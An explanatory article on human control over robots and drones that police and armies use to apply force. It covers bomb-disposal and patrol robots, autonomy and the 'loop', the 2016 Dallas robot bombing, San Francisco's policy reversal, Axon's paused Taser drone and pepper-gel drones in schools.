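# Human control over police and military robots that use force on people

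## How a person uses force through a robot

Police forces and armies use robots and drones to apply force to people from a distance. The machine may carry a weapon, such as a gas launcher, an electroshock arm or a machine gun, or be used as one, for example when someone drives it onto a man lying on the ground. An operator in another place watches through its cameras and controls it over a cable or a radio link. "Operator" here means anyone who drives or flies the robot or gives the command to use force through it.

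*Regulating Police Robots*, by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, uses "robot" for any mechanical object that senses the world, processes what it senses and acts on the result. This includes a drone flown by hand as well as a machine that patrols alone. The Policing Project's *Police Robots*, a model policy for American police, also counts both ground robots and drones as robots. Isaacs and colleagues found that police had seldom used force through either, though some departments and manufacturers were pushing to do so more often. People disagree sharply about whether police should arm these machines at all and whether software should ever choose the person force is used on, and both disputes depend on details of the equipment.

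### Four kinds of machine

Engineers designed the bomb-disposal robot to handle explosives, and police later used it against people. The best-known line is the Andros, from the Tennessee firm Peraton Remotec, which says it has more than 2,500 machines in the field. The company's *Product Catalog* lists robots from the 64-pound SR1, which one person can carry, to the 1,000-pound FX. Each has a jointed arm with a gripper. The operator sits at a rugged laptop or tablet with a game-style controller, looks through cameras on the body and arm, and talks and listens through a speaker and microphone. The larger models send and receive signals by radio or through a fibre-optic cable, which can be up to 2,000 feet long on the FX. Their radio reaches a kilometre or more with a clear line of sight and about half that without one.

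The robot's weapons are accessories, including a mount that fires gas canisters and other less-lethal rounds. Its firing circuits are meant to set off the tools that break up a bomb, but they can also set off other devices. The Congressional Research Service's *An Apparent First in U.S. Law Enforcement Use of Unmanned Ground Vehicles* identifies an older Andros, the Mark V-A1, as the robot Dallas police used to kill a gunman in 2016. Remotec listed that model's speed as 3.5 miles an hour, about as fast as a brisk walk.

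Patrol robots move around by themselves looking for signs of trouble. China's National Defense University built one called AnBot and showed it in Chongqing in April 2016. According to the state newspaper People's Daily, cited in Hong Kong Free Press (2016), AnBot carries an "electrically charged riot control tool" that control personnel deploy remotely. The analysts Peter Singer and Jeffrey Lin took the tool to be a Taser or an extendable cattle prod. *Dallas robot bomb highlights technology in policing* (Lever, 2016) quotes them as writing that only the human remote operators can fire it.

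Small drones are now ordinary police equipment. About 1,500 American police agencies have drone programmes, according to a Los Angeles Police Department figure reported in Bindman's *Calif. officers attach magnet to drone, disarm suspect inside home*. Most of these drones carry only cameras, but other equipment is easy to add. On June 18, 2026, Sacramento County deputies taped a vehicle recovery magnet to a drone, flew it into a garage and pulled a knife out of a man's hand. The drone was a DJI Avata 2, which sells to hobbyists for $999 (DroneXL, 2026).

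Armed ground robots for soldiers have a longer and less successful history. In 2007 the US Army sent three machines called SWORDS to Iraq, each with a light machine gun that a soldier controlled from a terminal. Magnuson, in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, reported that they were kept behind sandbags because senior commanders thought them unsafe to send on combat missions. The Army had a requirement for 80 more but never fielded them. The manufacturer, Foster-Miller, then developed a successor, MAARS. Dubiel (2008), in *Robots can stand in for Soldiers during risky missions*, described a demonstration of MAARS to military police. It had a machine gun in a turret that turned full circle, up to seven cameras, a loudspeaker, a siren, a microphone and a range of up to three kilometres.

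### From finding a person to giving aid

Using force through any of these machines has eight steps: finding the person, identifying them, judging the threat, warning them, aiming, firing, stopping, and giving aid. An officer at the scene may do most of these in a few seconds, several of them at once. The operator has to do each one with the equipment the machine carries.

An operator looks for a person through the robot's cameras. An officer who looks round a door sees a wide scene and hears where a noise comes from, but risks being shot. An operator can send the robot in instead and study a dark corner for as long as the batteries last. The large surveillance camera on an Andros robot rises on a mast and turns all the way round, and an optional thermal camera shows body heat. But the operator sees separate pictures, up to four at a time on one model, and has to remember to look behind the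 robot. The person inside can also cover the camera or disable the machine. During a siege at a hotel in Lubbock, Texas, in September 2024, a man threw a sheet over the bomb squad's robot and the operator had to shake it off, according to Counter-IED Report's *Texas*. Another barricaded man shot down a drone, according to CBS News' *Suspect barricaded in Sacramento County home detained after shooting down drone*.

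An officer identifying someone face to face can compare them with a photograph, ask their name and notice how they answer. A robot's operator has a zoom lens and two-way audio. Several of the Andros cameras switch to black and white in poor light, which makes it hard to match a description like "red jacket". Isaacs and colleagues note that some police robots carry facial recognition software, which proposes an identity that a person may or may not check. Identification was easy in the Sacramento case because police had tracked a particular wanted man to the house. At a military checkpoint, one of the scenes in the MAARS demonstration, the person approaching may be a stranger.

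A person using force through a robot has to **judge the threat**, and the Sacramento video shows how hard this can be. Deputies had earlier seen the man with a firearm. The drone's camera now showed him on the garage floor with one hand hidden and a knife in the other, Police1 reported. He looked to the deputies as if he was either playing dead or lying in wait, according to CBS News' *Sacramento County deputies use drone to disarm suspect in standoff*. He was doing neither, but the team established that he had an altered level of consciousness only after the knife was out of the garage, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Drone Uses Magnet to Disarm Standoff Suspect* (2026).

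An officer beside him might have heard his breathing or seen his eyes, but might also have been stabbed. Through the camera, the deputies could see his posture and the knife, but they had to guess his state of mind. Using the drone also gave them time to think of a magnet. *United Nations Human Rights Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement* (2019) recommends this kind of delay where it makes violence less likely and puts nobody else at risk. The deputies' misreading did no harm because the tool was a magnet, but with a gun on the drone, it could have killed a man who was barely conscious.

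An officer warns a person by shouting and watches for a reaction. An operator can speak through the robot, and MAARS could also sound a siren or fire warning shots over a person's head. Silence is hard to interpret, though. The man in the garage had stopped responding to negotiators, which looks like defiance only if he could hear them, and a microphone would not show whether he could.

**Aim.** A robot's camera sits next to its weapon, so the operator can't look along the barrel as they could with a handheld weapon and has to allow for the gap. Remotec sells a sighting camera to help with this, and a small laser that puts a dot on the target. Some of its bomb-disposal tools use two lasers, whose dots merge at the correct distance. MAARS had a laser range finder to work out where its rounds would fall. On some newer weapons, software takes over more of the tracking and aiming. If the robot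 itself is the weapon, the operator aims by steering it.

To fire, the operator presses a button that sends a signal over the link and closes a circuit on the robot. The Andros FX has seven firing circuits, each isolated from the others. Remotec recommends cable over radio, partly because nobody can jam a cable or listen in on it. With either link, the video and the command both arrive slightly late, so a moving person may no longer be exactly where the screen shows them.

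Whether an operator can stop using force once it has begun depends mostly on the weapon. An operator can pull back a shock arm or cease firing a machine gun, but gas keeps working after the launcher is empty, and an explosive charge can't be stopped once it detonates. An officer in the room can stop firing when a person opens their hands, while a robot's operator can see this only if the camera and link are working at that moment, possibly in a room full of gas. In Lubbock, the operator fired tear gas into the hotel room, the man crawled out through the broken window some minutes later, and the operator then drove the robot on top of him. It is hard to tell from a screen whether a person in that position is still fleeing or has given up.

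Robots are least useful for giving aid. They cannot press on a wound or check an airway. The Andros catalogue includes a tool kit for dragging a person clear and cutting off an explosive vest, but no medical equipment. The Nightly's *Police robot outsmarts suspect and runs him over during standoff in Texas* describes how a tactical team in Lubbock had to walk in and take the man to an ambulance. In Sacramento, deputies sent in a four-legged robot to clear debris and then a live police dog to seize the man, whose only reported injury was a dog bite.

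### Remote operation, autonomy and the loop

All of these cases involved remote operation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance and makes each significant choice, using video and a radio or cable link. Autonomy means that software performs some function, such as steering, tracking or firing, without a person's command at that moment.

Isaacs and colleagues describe a scale of robot autonomy on which the same robot can sit at different points for different tasks. At one end, the operator controls everything the robot does. Further along, the robot brakes by itself before a wall, or travels to a point on the map while the operator watches and can override it. At the far end, the operator sets a goal, such as a night patrol, and leaves the robot to carry it out.

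*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) splits a weapon into four functions: mobility, navigation, targeting and trigger. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers by itself against a target that a person has chosen. Samsung's sentry gun uses motion detectors to pick out targets automatically, but its trigger is not autonomous. Both weapons are partly autonomous, but that term doesn't specify which functions a person controls.

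AnBot, a Chinese security robot, was designed to steer itself but to deliver an electric shock only when a person triggers it. Xiao Xiangjiang of the National Defense University said at the launch that it could "patrol, avoid obstacles, identify and recharge on its own", and that its weapons worked by remote control, according to domain-b's *China unveils robo cop that electrically zaps 'potential threats'*. Nextgov's *Chinese Government Unveils ‘Security Robot’ to Squelch Riots* (2016) also reports that a monitoring team must activate the shock. These accounts come from the developer and state media, so they are evidence of how the makers meant AnBot to work, not of how it behaves on a street. A bystander could not tell whether a person controls the shock, because the robot would look the same either way.

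Even the Andros, among the most manually controlled of these robots, has some automatic functions, though none is involved in choosing whom to hurt. It can move its arm to a preset position and replay a movement backwards, and one model can keep the arm from hitting the robot's own body.

People usually describe that choice in terms of a loop, the cycle in which a system observes, decides and acts. A human is *in the loop* if the system uses no force until a person commands it. A human is *on the loop* if the software can use force by itself and the person can only watch and stop it. A human is *out of the loop* if the software uses force and nobody can intervene. AnBot, as its makers describe it, has a human in the loop. If they changed the software to pick out a threatening person and give the monitoring team five seconds to cancel the shock, the team would be on the loop. The robot would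 then shock the person if the team did nothing or the connection dropped. If the makers also removed the cancel button, the team would be out of the loop, though the robot would look the same in all three versions.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, after a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. A system with a human on the loop therefore counts as one, even though a person supervises it. The US military's definition, quoted in DefenseScoop (2023), expressly includes "operator-supervised" weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the Pentagon had dropped the word "human" before "operator" from its earlier version. The new text still defines an operator as a person, so the change probably matters less than it first appears. According to Just Security, a legal and policy forum, "autonomous weapons" has no settled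 meaning, and people routinely confuse such weapons with "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" ones.

By this definition, AnBot, the Andros, the Sacramento drone and SWORDS are not autonomous weapon systems. MAARS probably was not one either, but the manufacturer's sales pitch left this unclear. Its representative told soldiers that MAARS could pinpoint the direction of incoming shots "and return fire", but did not say whether a person would fire the weapon.

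### Lethal and less-lethal, police and military

Less-lethal weapons, such as pepper spray, tear gas, electroshock devices and rubber or sponge rounds, are meant to incapacitate or deter people with a low risk of death. UN Human Rights avoids the older term "non-lethal" because any weapon can kill, and it warns in particular about the risk to children, elderly people and people with certain health problems. In a report quoted by Common Dreams (2014), Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, worried that officials might rely on the words "less lethal" and fail to ask whether the force was more than the situation required. The label describes the weapon and not the robot carrying it. The same MAARS robot, for example, could use rubber projectiles, tear gas and live rounds. The label also doesn't cover cases where an operator drives a robot onto someone,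 and the harm then depends a good deal on whether the robot weighs 64 pounds or 1,000.

Police and soldiers can use much the same hardware under very different rules. Law-enforcement rules allow force only when it is necessary and proportionate to the threat that the particular person poses. The rules for the conduct of hostilities allow attacks on enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat. Which rules apply depends on the activity, so the UN guidance also covers soldiers who are doing police work. Heyns asked whether remote-controlled weapons should be as readily acceptable in policing as in war. The American policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, binds only the department's own organisations, so it does not cover city police forces. Police do get robots from the US military, however, including 479 bomb-disposal robots between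 2006 and 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service. American troops in Iraq had improvised a weapon out of a small robot called the Marcbot, Singer said after the Dallas killing, years before any US police force was known to have done the same.

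## The case for lethal force by remote control as a last resort

American police may already kill a person who is about to kill someone else, if nothing less will stop the attack. People who want police to have lethal robots mostly accept that rule, and argue that robots would let officers carry it out at less risk to themselves. For example, police may be justified in shooting a gunman but only able to get a clear shot by sending an officer down a hallway he is firing into. If they send a robot instead, no officer has to face his fire, and the gunman is no worse off than if an officer had shot him.

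Criminologist David Klinger sees no legal difficulty in police using lethal force by remote control. Police may shoot a dangerous person or run them over, so he thinks they may use an explosive too. The law "doesn't discriminate among sorts of delivery systems for deadly force", he said in Scientific American's *Are Robots Still Just "Tools" When They Are Used to Kill?* Matt Scherer (2016), in *Op-ed*, adds that officers who fear for their lives can panic and kill someone who was no threat. A person driving a robot from a safe room has less reason to panic, so robots might improve decisions about lethal force as well as protect officers. But Scherer also worried that police would use such a safe method too readily.

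The argument works only if police have no other way to stop the gunman without losing more lives. It can be checked against one American killing.

### Dallas, July 2016

On July 7, 2016, about 800 people marched through downtown Dallas to protest police killings of Black men. Just before 9 p.m., as the march was ending, a 25-year-old Army veteran named Micah Johnson began shooting at the officers guarding it. In the first minutes he killed Senior Corporal Lorne Ahrens and Officers Michael Krol and Patricio Zamarripa. He then killed Brent Thompson, a transit police officer, outside El Centro College, and shot Sergeant Michael Smith from a second-floor window of the college. Police1's *Timeline* lists nine officers and two civilians as wounded.

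Officers followed a trail of blood upstairs and trapped Johnson at about 9:15. He was around a corner, about 30 feet away, and his rifle rounds went through the drywall between them. The two sides exchanged more than 200 rounds during the standoff.

Larry Gordon, a police negotiator, talked to Johnson for about four hours. He was trying to persuade Johnson to surrender, but he told NBC DFW that he also had to keep him in the same place while the team worked out what to do with him. Johnson said he was going to die that night and refused to give his name. According to Police1's *Inside the Dallas ambush* (2026), Gordon offered to let him tell his story to television crews, and Johnson answered that the talking was over. Police chief David Brown then decided to send in the robot.

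*STANDOFF* (Thompson, 2020) describes several other plans the tactical team had considered. Tear gas might have driven Johnson out shooting, and many officers had come without gas masks. They could have fired heavy rifles through the wall, but they didn't know exactly where he was, and there might still have been students in the building. One of their robots could hold a shotgun, but it was slow and he would probably have disabled it first. WFAA (2021), a Dallas television station that reconstructed the night from police video and interviews, reports that the team also considered coming through the ceiling, coming down the outside of the building, or waiting. They judged the first two too dangerous for the officers, and feared that if they waited, Johnson might charge them in the narrow hallway.

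Senior Corporal Jeremy Borchardt suggested sending a robot with an explosive. His sergeant, Josh Hertel, refused at first because a blast indoors could injure the officers nearby, and if they moved back to a safe distance, Johnson might get away and kill more people. Borchardt replied that department orders let officers use any available weapon once deadly force was justified, and Hertel agreed. Brown approved the plan. Police told Johnson that the robot was bringing him a phone, and at about 1:28 a.m. the explosion killed him.

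Brown said that day that the other options "would have exposed our officers to grave danger" (Halcli and Frazee, 2016, *Robot-delivered lethal explosive in Dallas police standoff was a first, experts say*). Two days later he told CNN that he would do the same again and that Johnson would have hurt more officers (The Washington Times, 2016). He also said the choice "wasn't an ethical dilemma for me" (DW, *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb*).

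### What the operator controlled

People, not software, decided where the robot went and when to detonate its charge. Borchardt drove the robot down the hallway by remote control, watched Johnson through its camera and decided when it was close enough. He pressed the detonator twice and nothing happened. As he pressed it a third time, a teammate pressed a backup, which set off the charge.

Experts said that Dallas had not used an autonomous weapon, because a person controlled the robot. Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence, told Scientific American that a human was "still very much in the loop" and compared the robot to a remotely flown military drone. But he worried that replacing that human with a computer would be a small step. Pete Blair, who directs a police training centre at Texas State University, told Halcli and Frazee that responsibility works as it does with a police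 sniper, where the officer answers for the shot and the commander for the order. Scherer likewise thought that the operator was as liable as if he had walked over and placed the bomb himself.

Remote force was also unusually easy to justify in Dallas because the police did not have to judge the threat through a camera. Johnson had shot at the officers in the hallway, and one of them had talked to him for hours. In the Sacramento garage, deputies had to work out from a video feed whether a silent man was dangerous.

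The camera did matter in the last few seconds, when Borchardt saw Johnson crouch with his rifle up and then almost lie down in front of the robot. He took this to mean that Johnson expected officers to rush in behind it. Given what Johnson had said and done, Borchardt was probably right, but he was still guessing at Johnson's intentions, and Johnson thought he was about to get a phone.

### Whether police could have waited

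The team's case against gas is fairly strong. Gas can also be more dangerous than it sounds. In 2011, police in Tennessee used a robot to fire tear gas into a suspect's mobile home, which then caught fire and burned down. The man escaped unharmed.

The case against waiting is harder to judge. The Dallas team dealt with barricaded people nearly every week and normally tried to talk them out. By about 10 p.m. they had Johnson more or less contained. Borchardt had urged the officers to move back behind the stairwell's concrete walls, and he had put one of the team's robots in the hallway as a lookout, so its camera would give them an extra second or two of warning if Johnson came out. But Johnson was well armed, had fired at them repeatedly and said he had planted bombs, which turned out to be false. Gordon, who had talked to him the longest, was sure Johnson would never give up and thought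 using the robot against him was the right decision.

This is reasonable evidence that waiting was dangerous, but weaker evidence that it was more dangerous than an officer's job normally is. Nearly all of it comes from the officers involved. An expert quoted by the Congressional Research Service said the police's duty to protect the public includes "protecting some people who do some bad things".

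An independent review might have helped to settle this, but Dallas does not seem to have published one. Investigators did conduct an 18-month criminal investigation, collecting 170 hours of body-camera video and interviewing more than 240 people, according to Jubenal Aguilar in a local college newspaper. On January 31, 2018, prosecutors announced that a grand jury had declined to charge the officers. The district attorney said the jury had to decide whether the force was reasonable in the circumstances, the Associated Press reported in *No charges for Dallas officers who killed sniper during rally* (Las Vegas Review-Journal, 2018). Her office would not say what evidence the jurors had seen.

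The police department also resisted releasing its records. WFAA asked for the investigation file in October 2018, but most of the video it received was released only in 2021, after the state attorney general had sided with the station. In 2020 a later Dallas chief, Renee Hall, said while presenting a review of that summer's protests that the department had never produced an after-action report, according to Central Track's *Council Members Are Blasting DPD’s Formal Review*. So the official finding on 2016 is that nobody should face charges. Other police forces can't learn from it whether Dallas had really run out of options, or how to decide that for themselves.

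### Whether the exception has spread

Blair expected other forces to follow Dallas's example, but other experts thought the circumstances were so unusual that few departments would ever need the tactic. Brookings' *Lethal robot marks a shift in policing tactics* defended the killing because police were certain who the gunman was and knew he was an imminent danger, but argued that such robots have little place in regular police work.

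Those who doubted that the Dallas killing would start a trend have so far been right, at least in the United States, though Haitian security forces have since used explosive drones against gangs. Fortune (February 2023) described Dallas as the only known case of local American police killing a suspect with a robot that an officer controlled. Police1's tenth-anniversary interview with Gordon in 2026 calls it the first and doesn't mention another. Such a killing would be hard to keep quiet, so there probably hasn't been a second.

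Lack of demand may be part of the reason police haven't repeated the tactic in ten years. Michael White, a criminologist at Arizona State University, said that manufacturers had made special mines for ending standoffs but departments didn't want them (Har and Lauer, 2022, *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*). The ten years without a repeat suggest that police can treat the tactic as exceptional. But for most of that time departments had no written permission to use it, so the record is weaker evidence of what would happen if cities started granting permission.

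### San Francisco and Oakland

In 2022, two California cities considered letting police use lethal force by remote control as a last resort. A new state law, AB 481, required police to list their military-style equipment and get local politicians to approve rules for using it. San Francisco's police had 17 robots, 12 of them working, and had never used one to attack anybody.

The San Francisco police's first draft policy did not mention lethal force by robot. Aaron Peskin, who chaired the committee reviewing it, added a sentence: "Robots shall not be used as a Use of Force against any person." Mission Local (2022) reported that the police crossed this out and wrote that robots could be used to kill when there was an imminent risk of death to officers or the public and that risk outweighed "any other force option available to SFPD". The wording is muddled, since a risk can't outweigh an option.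 Peskin accepted the change because the police had persuaded him that lethal force might sometimes be the only option.

On November 29, 2022, the city's Board of Supervisors approved the policy by 8 votes to 3, after tightening the wording. Only the police chief, the assistant chief of operations or the deputy chief of special operations could authorise using a robot for deadly force. Officers also had to try other kinds of force or de-escalation first, or evaluate them and conclude that they would not work. The text, which the digital-rights group EFF quoted in full, therefore let a commander consider the alternatives and skip them, although the public broadcaster KQED reported that officers would have to try them first. Supervisor Hillary Ronen proposed requiring officers to actually try the alternatives, but the board refused.

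Ronen's version would have been too strict for a case like Dallas, where officers had good reasons not to use gas. The board could have required police to try any alternative that didn't put more lives at risk, which is closer to what "last resort" normally means.

San Francisco police said they needed the option because mass violence was becoming more common. Chief William Scott called it "a last resort option" in *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots 22-172* (2022). The department's examples were the gunman who fired from a Las Vegas hotel room in 2017 and a suicide bomber. Supervisor Dean Preston replied that setting off a bomb in a hotel was probably a bad idea, and EFF pointed out that the robot's bomb could detonate a suicide bomber's device. Dallas police had done much the same inside a college, so Preston's point isn't decisive, but neither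 example was a clear case of a robot saving lives.

The department was also vague about what it would do, and a spokesman told Mission Local that it had no specific plan. In its statement, the department said it had no plans to put guns on robots, and described an explosive charge that would break into a building and "incapacitate or disorient" the person inside, possibly killing them. In Dallas, by contrast, police set out to kill a man whose position they roughly knew.

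The policy needed a second vote, which is usually a formality. In the week between the votes, the story became national news and protesters gathered outside City Hall. On December 6 the board instead barred police from using robots to kill and sent the question back to committee. According to KQED's *In Reversal, SF Temporarily Bans Police From Using Robots to Kill*, five supervisors changed sides, including Gordon Mar, who said arming robots would not make people safer. The Associated Press called the vote unanimous in Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022). But KQED names three supervisors who objected, and the ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco's Killer Robot Debate* gives the result as 8 to 3.

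Oakland's police had dropped a similar plan that October, within a week of a public outcry, according to EFF (2022). They had discussed a bomb-disposal tool that fits on a robot and fires a blank shotgun shell, and admitted that they could load it with live rounds in an emergency. Mission Local reported that the police hoped to return to the plan.

### Improvising or writing a rule

Dallas had no rule of this kind. Brown said his officers improvised the plan in 15 or 20 minutes. MuckRock's *Dallas Police release training materials regarding its now infamous bomb robot* found nothing in the department's robot training records about using the machine to kill, and Gawker's *The Dallas Police Department Was Completely Winging It* reported that the department had no protocol for robots. The safety of everyone nearby therefore depended on a few experienced officers. Hertel raised the right problems,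 but another sergeant might not have.

A written rule can set in advance who decides and what they must check, and it lets the public object before anyone dies, as San Franciscans did. Critics fear it also makes an emergency measure routine. San Francisco's draft gave them reason to, because it allowed police to take robots to any arrest or search with a warrant. Police could use them to kill only if someone's life was at imminent risk, but EFF argued that courts often fail to enforce that standard.

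The draft also left out most of what made Dallas defensible. Johnson had already killed five people and was still shooting, police had him surrounded, and a negotiator had tried for hours to get him to surrender. A rule could require most of these conditions, which would be safer than improvising. San Francisco's draft would have let a commander use a robot against someone who had not yet hurt anybody, without trying to negotiate first.

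Police with no rule on robots can still use one to kill, because they can fall back on their general policy on deadly force, as Borchardt did. Jennifer Tu of the American Friends Service Committee, who was following how California police applied the new law, understood that most departments' policies didn't mention robots.

The version of San Francisco's policy on the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* page states, "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." Peskin first proposed a broader ban, which would have stopped police from using a robot for any kind of force against a person.

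## The case for robots that stop people without killing them

San Francisco's rule forbids only deadly force, so its wording does not rule out a robot with pepper spray or an electroshock weapon. Supporters of such robots point out that police usually justify shooting someone by saying an officer or a bystander was about to die. If a man with a knife charges at a robot, the worst he can do is break it. Justin Marston, whose company sells drones for use against school gunmen, told KERA News (2025), "Nobody cares when a drone gets shot." The robot's operator can keep talking, or try a shock that may not work, where an officer in the same place might have fired a gun.

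A robot with a less-lethal weapon is easier to justify than one that kills, because it should protect the suspect as well as the officer. The argument is strongest when the suspect threatens only the officer. It is weaker when a gunman is firing into a crowd, because police have to stop him at once and more people may die while they try a weapon that doesn't work.

Police sometimes need no weapon at all. Sacramento deputies used a drone and a magnet to take a knife from a man in a garage. If they had gone in themselves and he had lunged at them, they might have shot him. But he was barely conscious, so nobody knows whether the magnet would work on someone gripping a knife and ready to use it.

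### Axon's Taser drone

Most proposals do involve a weapon. The best known came from Axon, the Arizona company that makes the Taser, an electroshock weapon used by nearly all American police departments. Axon had an AI Ethics Board of 12 outside academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials, which had already persuaded the company not to put facial recognition on body cameras. More than a year before telling the public about Project ION, Axon asked the board to assess it. Police would use a drone armed with a Taser to stop a gunman, instead of shooting him, when it was too dangerous for officers to get close.

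According to The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school*, the board members quickly ruled out using the drone on protesters or at the border, but they took the main proposal seriously, with standoffs like the one in Dallas in mind. Barry Friedman, the law professor who chaired the board and co-wrote *Regulating Police Robots*, said every member understood why police might want to use less-lethal force from a distance. Police on the board described shootings in their own departments where such a drone might have saved a life.

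The board worked out how a pilot might run, then voted 8 to 4 against it in spring 2022. Its doubts were largely about the police who would buy the drone. Max Isaacs, a lawyer who helped with the assessment, said officers had used ordinary Tasers on schoolchildren, elderly people and people in handcuffs. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, and Friedman said some members couldn't trust them all with the drone, however well the board designed it. The board also feared that police would use more force overall. These are good reasons not to sell the drone to every department that wants one, but they don't show that a careful department would misuse it. Four members were willing to let a limited pilot go ahead.

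A few weeks after the vote, a gunman killed 19 pupils and two teachers at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas, while police waited more than an hour to confront him. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, was "catastrophically disappointed" in the police, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. Within ten days of the shooting, he announced that Axon was developing Taser drones for schools. The drones would wait inside the building, security cameras would help find the gunman, and a human operator would give the signal to launch. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* reported that Smith compared the drones to fire sprinklers.

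The board had never considered this use, and Friedman had begged Smith to consult it before going public. The idea also had practical problems. A Taser can't get through body armour, which school gunmen often wear, and a drone can't open a door. Friedman said the company's answer was to cut holes in all the doors. Even Mecole Jordan-McBride, a Chicago community organiser who had voted for the police pilot, found the school plan "fanciful". Nobody can know which school a gunman will attack, so she wondered whether Axon meant to put a drone in every school in America.

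On June 6, 2022, nine of the 12 members resigned, and Axon paused the project. Smith called the school drone "an idea, not a product" in a statement printed in Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022).

Axon did not drop the idea entirely. That September it set up a new advisory council, led by one of its own executives. In January 2023 Smith demonstrated new drone technology at a company conference. The same month, former board members published a report recommending that a person should make every decision to use force through a drone, and that police should need approval from local lawmakers to have one. In July Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, some of which carry a device that startles people with a noise as loud as a semi-automatic rifle.

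As of September 2023, Axon was still exploring a Taser drone but had nothing for sale, and it had promised never to build a lethal one. Later press reports treat the project as over, though Axon had only called it a pause. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026) reports that Axon halted the project in 2022, and DroneXL's *Mithril Defense Puts Pepper-Gel Drones in High School Hallways* (2026) describes it as scrapped.

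Axon also reviewed the Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings and said officers could probably have used such a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of them. It said drones and a better handheld Taser together might avert up to 72%. Axon wouldn't explain its analysis to The Markup, so these figures deserve little weight. A drone can only help if it arrives before the officer has to fire, and it is hard to see how Axon could have judged that from a database. The estimate also depends on police using the drone in place of a gun, rather than mainly on people they would never have shot.

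### Drones in school corridors

A smaller company has since built something close to what Smith described, with pepper gel instead of a Taser. Marston and Bill King, a retired Navy SEAL, founded Mithril Defense in Austin, Texas, in 2023 and called their system Campus Guardian Angel. Marston had seen small drones work well against armed soldiers in Ukraine and thought a less-lethal version might have saved lives in Uvalde. In July 2026, nine schools were due to have the system: three in Florida, one in Colorado and five in Georgia, which had not yet chosen its schools.

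Deltona High School, north of Orlando, was the first to install it. WTXL's *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus* reports that the school has 13 boxes of three drones each, in places such as the cafeteria, the gym and several classrooms. The company chose a few busy locations rather than trying to cover the whole school.

A teacher sets off the system with a panic button or a phone app. DroneXL reports that a camera with weapon-detection software can also raise the alarm, so it is important for someone to check that the threat is real. Von Quednow reports in *Drones are the latest buzzy tech aimed at stopping a school shooting* that in October 2025, an AI security system in Baltimore County flagged a student's empty bag of chips as a possible gun. Once the team in Austin confirms a threat, it launches three drones from the nearest box.

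The pilots sit in Austin too, more than 1,000 miles from Deltona. They steer using the drones' cameras and a three-dimensional map of the school, which the company builds with the software behind the video game Fortnite. Blad (2026) reports in *Drones to Stop School Shootings* that the team had five pilots from competitive drone racing, as well as former emergency dispatchers and police tactical officers. The company advertises the drones as remotely operated. King told the news agency AFP that people often ask whether artificial intelligence operates them and are reassured that it doesn't, according to Dawn's *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026).

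The company aims to reach a gunman within 15 seconds of the alarm. Marston gave The Washington Times (2025) a fuller timetable, in which his team responds in 5 seconds, confronts the gunman in 15 and has weakened or incapacitated him by 50. He said speed matters because most of the shooting happens in the first two minutes, before police can usually arrive.

Pilots can talk to the gunman through a loudspeaker, distract him with a siren and strobe lights, ram him at up to 60 miles an hour, or spray him with pepper gel, which soldiers may not use as a method of warfare. In November 2025 the company described these as steps, starting with an order to drop the gun and ending with a collision. By May 2026 its director of tactical operations, Khristof Oborski, had told AFP that if someone was already shooting people, the pilots would go straight to ramming or gel. Published weights for the drone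 range from about two to six pounds. At the same speed, a six-pound drone hits with three times the energy of a two-pound one, which matters for anyone struck by mistake.

### Who decides to use the gel

Reports conflict on who authorises force. The Washington Times reported in November 2025 that only a sworn school district officer could do so. In April 2026, DroneXL, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that the pilots reserve the right to act independently, although Marston said they defer to police in most cases. The company may have changed its rule between the two reports.

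The 15-second target makes the stricter rule hard to follow. In that time the pilot would have to find the gunman, contact an officer who may be running towards the shooting, describe what is on the screen and get an answer. An officer could approve force in advance, but would then be relying on the pilot to identify the right person. If the company keeps to its timetable, the pilot will probably often decide in practice whether to use force on a particular person. That pilot is a private employee in another state, and the person on the screen may be a child. Schools should at least be told in writing which rule applies before they install the drones.

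Curtis Lavarello, who runs a school security consultancy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a pilot might mistake a fleeing student or a police officer for the gunman. Campus Guardian Angel has up to $5 million in insurance for each injury to a bystander from a pepper round or flash grenade. But Yona, in *Spicy Solution or Recipe for Disaster?*, points out that nobody yet knows whether a court would hold the school liable.

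Closed doors are a more basic problem, because the drones can't get through one until somebody opens it, Blad reports. The drones carry a spike for breaking windows, but it doesn't work on glass with ballistic film, and some schools buy window film to slow intruders. Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant, adds that several teachers often press their alarms at once, so the pilots may struggle to locate the gunman before he moves. The Uvalde gunman was in a classroom while police waited in the hall, so even the shooting that inspired the company might have been difficult for its drones.

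### What it costs and what anyone has tested

Schools pay about 50 cents per square foot a year to lease the system, or half that if they buy the equipment first. The company says this comes to roughly $8 per student a month, or $96 a year. Marguerite Roza, an education finance professor at Georgetown University, used figures supplied by The Washington Times to estimate about $20 per student a year, compared with $220 for a full-time security officer. The drones are cheaper than an officer by either estimate, but Marston says schools need officers as well, so the drones are an extra cost. Florida set aside $557,000 for its first three schools and has since approved another $564,000.

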